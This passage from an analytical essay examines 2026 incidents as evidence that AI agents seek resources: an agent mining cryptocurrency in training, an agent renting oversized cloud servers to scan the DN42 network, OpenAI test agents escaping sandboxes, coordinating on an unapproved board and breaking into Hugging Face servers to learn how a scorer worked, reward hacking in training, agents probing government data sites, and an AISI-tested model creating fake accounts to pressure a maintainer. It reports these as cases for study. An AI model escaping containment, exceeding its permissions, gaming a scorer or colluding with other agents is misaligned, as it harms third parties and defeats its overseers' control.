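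Hidden instructions in a project's files could have had the same effect by leading the agent to start mining. The team later built safety tests with malicious files and vulnerable packages in existing projects, so it knew of both dangers, but it did not report whether it had ruled them out in this incident. The team had read the logs, though, and may have had good reasons, not given in the paper, for blaming the agent.

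The address where the mining program sent its coins would be good evidence of why the program was running. An address from a well-known example script would suggest imitation, and one that security companies associate with criminals would suggest outside interference. If the agent had created a new account, saved the password and tried to spend the money on its task, that would be strong evidence of a plan.

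Based on the published evidence, imitation and outside interference both seem more likely than a plan to pay for computing power. It is hard to choose between the first two without the logs.

### What the mining case is evidence for

If the mining did not help the agent with its task, the case is weak evidence that agents seek computing power as an instrumental subgoal. The agent had more processor time than its task required and used the extra time for something else, whereas Omohundro's chess robot would have used it to play better chess.

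The mining still counts against the sceptics' claim that a system does such things only if somebody programs it to. By the team's account, nobody had written code for mining or asked for it. If the cause was exploration or imitation, the case is a counterexample both to that claim and to the broader one that a system must be either programmed or asked, whether or not the mining was useful. But if a contaminated package did the mining, a criminal had explicitly programmed it, and the case doesn't refute the sceptics' claim.

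The case is also not an example of capture. The processors belonged to the operator, and the paper mentions attempts to reach internal resources but does not report that the agent got into any other organisation's computers.

### A cloud bill of $6,531

The second agent left a much clearer record of its reasons because it explained them to strangers. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes the events from the point of view of the network's members. DN42 is a private network on which hobbyists practise the techniques that internet providers use to connect their networks. On 9 May 2026, the agent, which was working for a user called JertLinc, wrote to DN42's administrators that its user had asked it to join the network and "create an index" of it. It had a week to do this before its key for Amazon's cloud service expired.

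The agent asked the administrators to register it, since its instructions prevented it from writing code in shared projects. They told it to ask its owner for permission. According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post based largely on Lan Tian's, the owner agreed, and the agent submitted a plan later that day. The plan was to scan DN42's whole address range every hour from five large Amazon servers with a combined capacity of 100 gigabits per second. The agent told the administrators that the servers were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour".

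The plan could not have worked because the range contains too many addresses, about 2¹²⁰. By one member's rough estimate, contacting every address in a single block of 2⁶⁴ would take about 1,000 years at that speed. The range contains 2⁵⁶ such blocks, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, so the full scan would take about 7 × 10¹⁹ years. Ten times as many servers would still need 7 × 10¹⁸ years. An index would only need to cover the addresses that members use, and a small rented server could probably handle that.

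The agent also wrote that fast scans would ensure its data gathering "remains unobtrusive". Many members had connections of between 100 megabits and one gigabit per second, so the planned traffic was 100 to 1,000 times what one such connection could carry. DN42 tolerates scanning, but according to Lan Tian's post, members usually announce a scan on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate.

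About a day after the first message, the operator wrote that they had stopped the agent because of the charges, and promised to start a smaller one with a restricted key and a limit of 100 megabits per second. An email in the same user's name then asked the members for donations towards a bill of $6,531.30, but the members refused. The operator later wrote that Amazon had reduced the bill to $1,894.

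### Where the money went

The five servers do not account for the 24-hour bill of $6,531. Each had 48 virtual processors and 192 gibibytes of memory. Amazon rents servers of that size for a few dollars an hour, so five should cost a few hundred dollars a day. To reach $6,531, each would have had to cost about $54 an hour.

Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, attributes most of the bill to duplicate servers and load balancers, which distribute traffic between servers. When the agent ran into errors while setting up its servers, it repeated the whole setup, creating more duplicates with each attempt.

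That explanation is plausible, and it fits a member's complaint about "rogue agents spinning up 30 aws servers". But Cross attributes it to the operator, whom Cross wrongly identifies as Lan Tian, a member of the network who wrote about the incident. In the messages reproduced in the blog post, the operator says only that the cost was too high. Thirty servers would account for that cost only if each cost about $9 an hour, so there were probably other charges or more servers.

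The members may have added to the bill. Lan Tian writes that they silently agreed to waste the agent's tokens (the units of text for which AI companies charge) and its Amazon resources, and part of the post is about wasting its outgoing traffic. They also gave it pointless jobs, such as calculating how long its own scan would take. So the total is a poor measure of what the agent would have spent without their interference.

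The bill may not have been real. One member thought the first message didn't sound much like an agent and suspected a scam, and the later request for donations is consistent with that. The only evidence for the exact amount seems to come from the person asking for money. The blogger, who drafted the post with AI assistance, acknowledges not having verified the bill. The agent's messages and plan are more reliable evidence because many people saw them at the time.

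Cross also writes that the agent "resisted shutdown", but the evidence Cross gives is that it kept working while members tried to confuse it. The only person with authority to stop it was the operator, who seems to have done so without difficulty.

### Permission, usefulness and planning

| | Agent in Alibaba's training runs | Agent on DN42 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | To run code in a sandbox, but not to mine or to connect to outside machines | To rent servers with its operator's key, with no known spending limit |
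| Whose resources | Processors that the team had set aside for training | Amazon servers, rented in the operator's name |
| Use to the task | None that the team could see | The agent expected the servers to help, but its plan was impossible |
| Evidence of planning | Logs show that it started the steps, but its reasons are unpublished | A written proposal that justifies the servers by the speed of the scan |
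| Main doubt | Whether somebody else's software did the mining | How the bill arose, and whether it was genuine |

The DN42 agent is the better example of computing power as an instrumental subgoal. Its operator wanted an index and, as far as anyone knows, did not specify five large servers. The agent justified them as a way to scan faster. This is the pattern that Omohundro described, except that the agent was wrong about what more computing power would achieve. An agent may therefore seek resources even for tasks where they are useless, if it mistakenly believes they would help.

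But the operator had given the agent a key for renting servers, so it could get more of them without breaking a rule or breaking into anything. Its behaviour gives little reason to think it would have taken over computers without the key. When its instructions prevented it from writing code in shared projects, it asked for help and then for permission. An agent that obeys explicit prohibitions can still spend recklessly if nobody has set a limit.

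The agent chose the original five servers for a reason, but if Cross is right, it created the duplicates by repeating a command that had failed. Most of the $6,531 bill may therefore have come from a fault, so the total does not show how strongly the agent wanted computing power.

The two cases also call for different remedies. A spending limit enforced by Amazon or the operator would have stopped the DN42 agent, whatever its reasons, but it would not have stopped the mining, because Alibaba's team had already paid for those processors. A firewall that monitored for unusual traffic detected the mining, and the team responded by tightening its restrictions and training the model on examples of safe behaviour.

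### How common such behaviour is

Axios mentions that an agent built by Dan Botero, an engineer at the AI company Anon, "decided without prompting to find a job". It seems to have sought money unasked, though the article doesn't describe its instructions. The Block mentions a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde that accidentally gave away about $250,000 worth of its own cryptocurrency, apparently because it misread some data. Agents' errors can lose resources as well as gain them, and a list of only the agents that acquired too much would leave out such losses.

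About two months before JertLinc's agent appeared, another agent asked to join DN42 on its operator's instructions. It submitted a correct registration, but its network never connected to the others, and Lan Tian reports no trouble from it. Two agents are far too few to estimate how often agents cause trouble.

The Alibaba team could have estimated a rate, because it combined all its logs and analysed them statistically. Its account of the incident lists the categories of unsafe behaviour the analysis found but not how often each occurred. The chance of seeing a rare behaviour depends heavily on the number of episodes. The team trained ROME on more than a million records of agents at work. An agent that did something once in 100,000 episodes would do it about ten times in a million, often enough to set off a firewall repeatedly. An operator who used the same agent for 100 tasks would have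 only a 0.1% chance of seeing it.

Surveys of companies, by contrast, can make agent failures look more common than they are. Cross cites an April 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which found that most enterprises running AI agents had had at least one agent-related incident in the previous year. More than a third involved direct financial loss, though Cross's wording leaves unclear whether this means a third of incidents or of enterprises. These figures cover every kind of incident, and they count companies instead of tasks. If each task had a one in 10,000 chance of going wrong, a company that ran 10,000 tasks a year would have a 63% chance of at least one incident, so most companies could report incidents even if their agents rarely failed.

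Controlled tests, such as Zhang, Yu and colleagues' cluster experiment, come closer to providing a usable rate. Claude Sonnet 4 made forbidden copies in all ten of its trials, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did in ten. With so few trials, the true rate could be as low as about 74% for Sonnet 4 and as high as about 26% for 3.7 Sonnet, at 95% confidence, but the two models clearly differed. The extra copies would also have helped with the task, so the test is more relevant to instrumental convergence than the mining was. However, these rates do not measure how often an agent would break into someone else's computer.

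## The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's servers

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. People had asked the agents to hack something, but not Hugging Face.

### The test and its instructions

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a particular security flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI gave all three access to records of the incident.

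OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capabilities, so it ran the test without the filters that block hacking requests in its public products. It had also made the models less likely to refuse such requests, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). About 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

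OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. Many got out, communicated with one another and reached the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

### What the agents reached

The intrusion into Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. In its technical report, OpenAI counts 41 Hugging Face servers on which agents ran their own commands. The agents gained full control of at least one machine, collected passwords and keys for other systems, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data. Within 13 hours of their first command on Hugging Face's servers, they had administrator access across several groups of machines.

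Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own agents until 20 July, while investigating a second attack. In that attack, which OpenAI treats as a separate chain of events, agents had gained full administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

The agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers without permission, so they captured those servers. The intrusion is stronger evidence of capability than the instructed replication tests, in which researchers built easy targets and told agents to attack them. Hugging Face's servers were in everyday use, and the company was trying to protect them. The agents also coordinated on a large scale, but kept their access for only about two days.

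### How many agents took part

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, starting on 7 July. About 1,200 of them used an unapproved message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most about 6% used the board and at most about 3.5% joined the attack.

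These percentages probably understate how willing the agents were, because most of them may never have found the board. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% joined in. But that figure excludes agents that looked at the board and left, so it may overstate how willing a typical agent would have been.

The 700 agents did not decide independently. They read one another's messages, and some followed assignments from others. One agent hesitated because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The attack is therefore closer to one event than to 700 for the purpose of estimating how often something like this would happen.

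The difficulty of the tasks had a large effect. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. (ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to attack through the specified flaw.)

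This fits the earlier calculation that a system has the most reason to take risks when it is likely to fail. Time may explain part of the difference, because an agent with an easy task can finish before it finds the board. OpenAI found that the longer agents spent reasoning, the more likely they were to take part in the board.

### Learning how the scorer worked

Agents on the board soon discovered how to work out the flag for any task without attacking the program. But they concluded from ExploitGym's published paper that the scorer, the software that marks each attempt, would also check whether they had used the specified flaw. Many were trying to make the scorer accept an answer they had got by cheating. They hoped that Hugging Face's servers held information about how it worked.

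Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined, and label the reasons the agents gave. An agent could give several reasons, and the table shows how many agents gave each one.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
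| To gain shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| To reset the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

When the model assigned each agent one main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully. The scorer's lead over everything except solutions would remain even if many labels were wrong, but the order of the lower rows may not be reliable.

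In explaining the motive, OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. The two accounts are compatible, because an agent could use either a solution or knowledge of the scorer to pass a test it could not pass honestly. In both accounts, the agents broke in mainly for information.

The information would not have improved their scores. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so most of the agents could have submitted the answer they already had. Like the agent that rented large servers to scan DN42, the agents were wrong about what would help. Someone who knew how the scorer worked might have predicted that they had no reason to attack anyone.

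### Pooled computing power and generally useful access

OpenAI writes that the message board allowed agents to "pool work and computing power across separate evaluations". Each agent had a budget for its own task, but by dividing up jobs and sharing results, agents could put many budgets into one project. In one case, the agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer then organised work for hundreds of others.

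Nobody had assigned the budgets to these shared projects, so OpenAI had not approved this use of computing power. But pooling the budgets didn't give the agents more computing power in total, and they didn't have to capture anyone's computer to do it. The agents used Hugging Face's captured servers to copy data, collect credentials and reach more machines. Neither investigation describes them using the servers' processors to run models or large calculations.

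The incident is therefore weak evidence for the specific prediction that a system would capture computers to gain computing power, but better evidence for the more general idea that systems seek things useful for many purposes. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began looking for access, information and credentials that might help the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers had no definite plan for what it would find there, and reasoned that even failed attempts by other agents might contain new ideas.

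Omohundro's argument doesn't fully explain this behaviour. His chess robot seeks resources to achieve its own goal, whereas some of these agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for others. A few seem to have ended their runs early to do this. Some thought they had little to lose because they expected the scorer to fail them anyway. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

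Training may also have made the agents inclined to help one another. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. It believes the unauthorised communication began when models extended this habit to situations where they did not have the tool. If so, an agent might have helped the group because training had rewarded cooperation, without working out that cooperation would serve any goal.

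### Agents that objected

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted this, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Such behaviour is a problem for Ernest Davis's view that common sense would keep an AI system from doing foolish or harmful things. These agents understood what their instructions allowed, but most didn't give that enough weight to stop.

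Some agents stopped. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. In another case, an agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the other agents to agree. A second agent vetoed the email as manipulative, and the first dropped the idea.

Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely limited what agents did. In the records, they found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. The refusals show that the agents behaved differently from one another, even though nearly all of them used the same model. Small differences in what an agent had read or how it reasoned may have determined whether it took part.

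### Limits on the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with the company did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's research cluster, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI had restricted access to the research model, so they could not run it themselves or test how it would have acted under other conditions.

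The researchers had records from about 1,300 agents, many of which were millions of tokens long. To get through them, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra says the researchers do not believe the model deceived them, but that there is no way to confirm this.

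OpenAI did not pay the researchers but gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report before publication. The researchers said the report marks every removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that, while drafting, they had considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

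These limits make the agents' motives less certain than the basic facts. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently, and OpenAI found some of the same stolen credentials in its own investigation. But the evidence for why agents joined comes mostly from their written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that influenced their behaviour.

### Whether people caused the attack by asking for hacking

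Dubach makes the sceptics' point that people chose the goal, the tools, the computing power and the permissions. The goal was to break into software, and OpenAI had removed protections that might have prevented the attack. The incident is therefore not typical of what happens when someone gives an agent a job.

Training also encouraged some of the behaviour. OpenAI found a training task in which an agent had to reproduce a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original, copied it and received a high score. In another task, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took administrator control of its computer and changed the time, and training rewarded that too. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs that produced the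 research model.

OpenAI's later tests suggest that the safeguards make a large difference. The rate at which a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and harness of OpenAI's public products. These results were preliminary and came from the company responsible for the incident. Some risk would also remain if the original rate was high. For example, if one agent in 50 attacked outside systems, a hundredfold reduction would leave 200 attacks in a million equally difficult tasks.

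The agents' instructions named one program and one flaw, and included a warning that other approaches would fail. They were not a request to attack Hugging Face, so the attack is a counterexample to the claim that somebody must have either written the behaviour in code or requested it. Someone could defend the claim by reading the instructions as a request for any useful hacking, but Hugging Face could not tell from a request that broad whether its servers were at risk.

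Assigning a hacking task, removing safeguards and rewarding similar behaviour in training probably all made the attack more likely. To find out whether the hacking task was necessary, we need cases in which agents had a different kind of task.

### Attempts during simple searches for data

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that resulted from impossible tasks, persistent models and the influence of other agents. But its technical report describes related behaviour in training runs two months earlier, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open because its sandbox had no internet access. It tried and failed to break through that restriction. A few days later, a different agent needed a missing file of protein data and left a note asking other agents for it, which started the first message board.

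Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies AI systems, examined public records from a web security service that agents had been using to get around restrictions. Their paper, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), reports three attempts to hack providers of public data: the University of New Mexico on 25 and 26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. The researchers linked at least some of the activity to groups of agents that others had already traced to OpenAI.

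Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes The New York Times as reporting that OpenAI confirmed all three attempts. According to the newspaper, the agents had been collecting fairly mundane data and turned to hacking when they had trouble getting it. Cable and colleagues found no evidence that any of the attempts succeeded. They concluded that malicious activity "can arise instrumentally to solve mundane tasks like information retrieval".

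The records also show how a search can escalate as each attempt fails. On 6 March, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics first requested them directly, then tried a service that converts web pages to text, and then tried a more complicated way around the restriction. It was not trying to hack the provider.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) described two more failed attempts, against a US Department of Education website and Library and Archives Canada. Agents made more than 200,000 requests to the American site on 17 June while looking for school statistics. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) notes that the data seemed to match a question about school counsellors and bullying in DeepSearchQA, a Google test of how well AI systems find information.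 Transluce did "not confidently attribute" these two attempts to OpenAI, although the tactics were similar.

Some news reports describe the activity in stronger terms. *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) names sites belonging to the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* also reports access to government data. Much of the data on such websites is public, so an agent can access it without breaking in. Cable and colleagues found no case in their records of agents obtaining non-public information from the government sites.

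The security company Asymmetric Security counted 55 websites from which OpenAI's agents had taken data, according to *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026). Most of the data was public, so the count does not mean there were 55 break-ins. The company also found attempts to create accounts and to find files that organisations had exposed by mistake.

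These cases show that an agent doesn't need a hacking task to attempt a break-in. The models had presumably learned hacking skills before anyone asked them to look up statistics, so the cases don't show that such skills or training are unnecessary. The agents tried to get data from websites, but none is known to have run its own code on the sites it attacked, so the cases aren't evidence that an agent took over a computer. Nobody has published the total number of similar searches, so the share that led to an attack is unknown.

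An agent can also interfere with someone else's system during an everyday task, without anything as elaborate as a hacking attempt. The Australian government's cybersecurity agency (ASD, 2026) describes an AI assistant whose user wanted to book a gym class. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved either step, and the assistant could not restore the customer's place.

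### A second hacking test, in Britain

Soon after the Hugging Face intrusion, agents under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took sustained action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The agents had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were disabled. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which dates the incident to 25 to 28 July and reports 19 instances of unauthorised action in 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, or about 16% of attempts if each instance came from a different one. The agents did not succeed, and AISI knew of no harm.

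The model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, so such behaviour is not limited to OpenAI's models. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. As at OpenAI, the model was assigned to hack and the usual safeguards were off, so the incident does not help to show how much of the behaviour came from the task and how much from the model.
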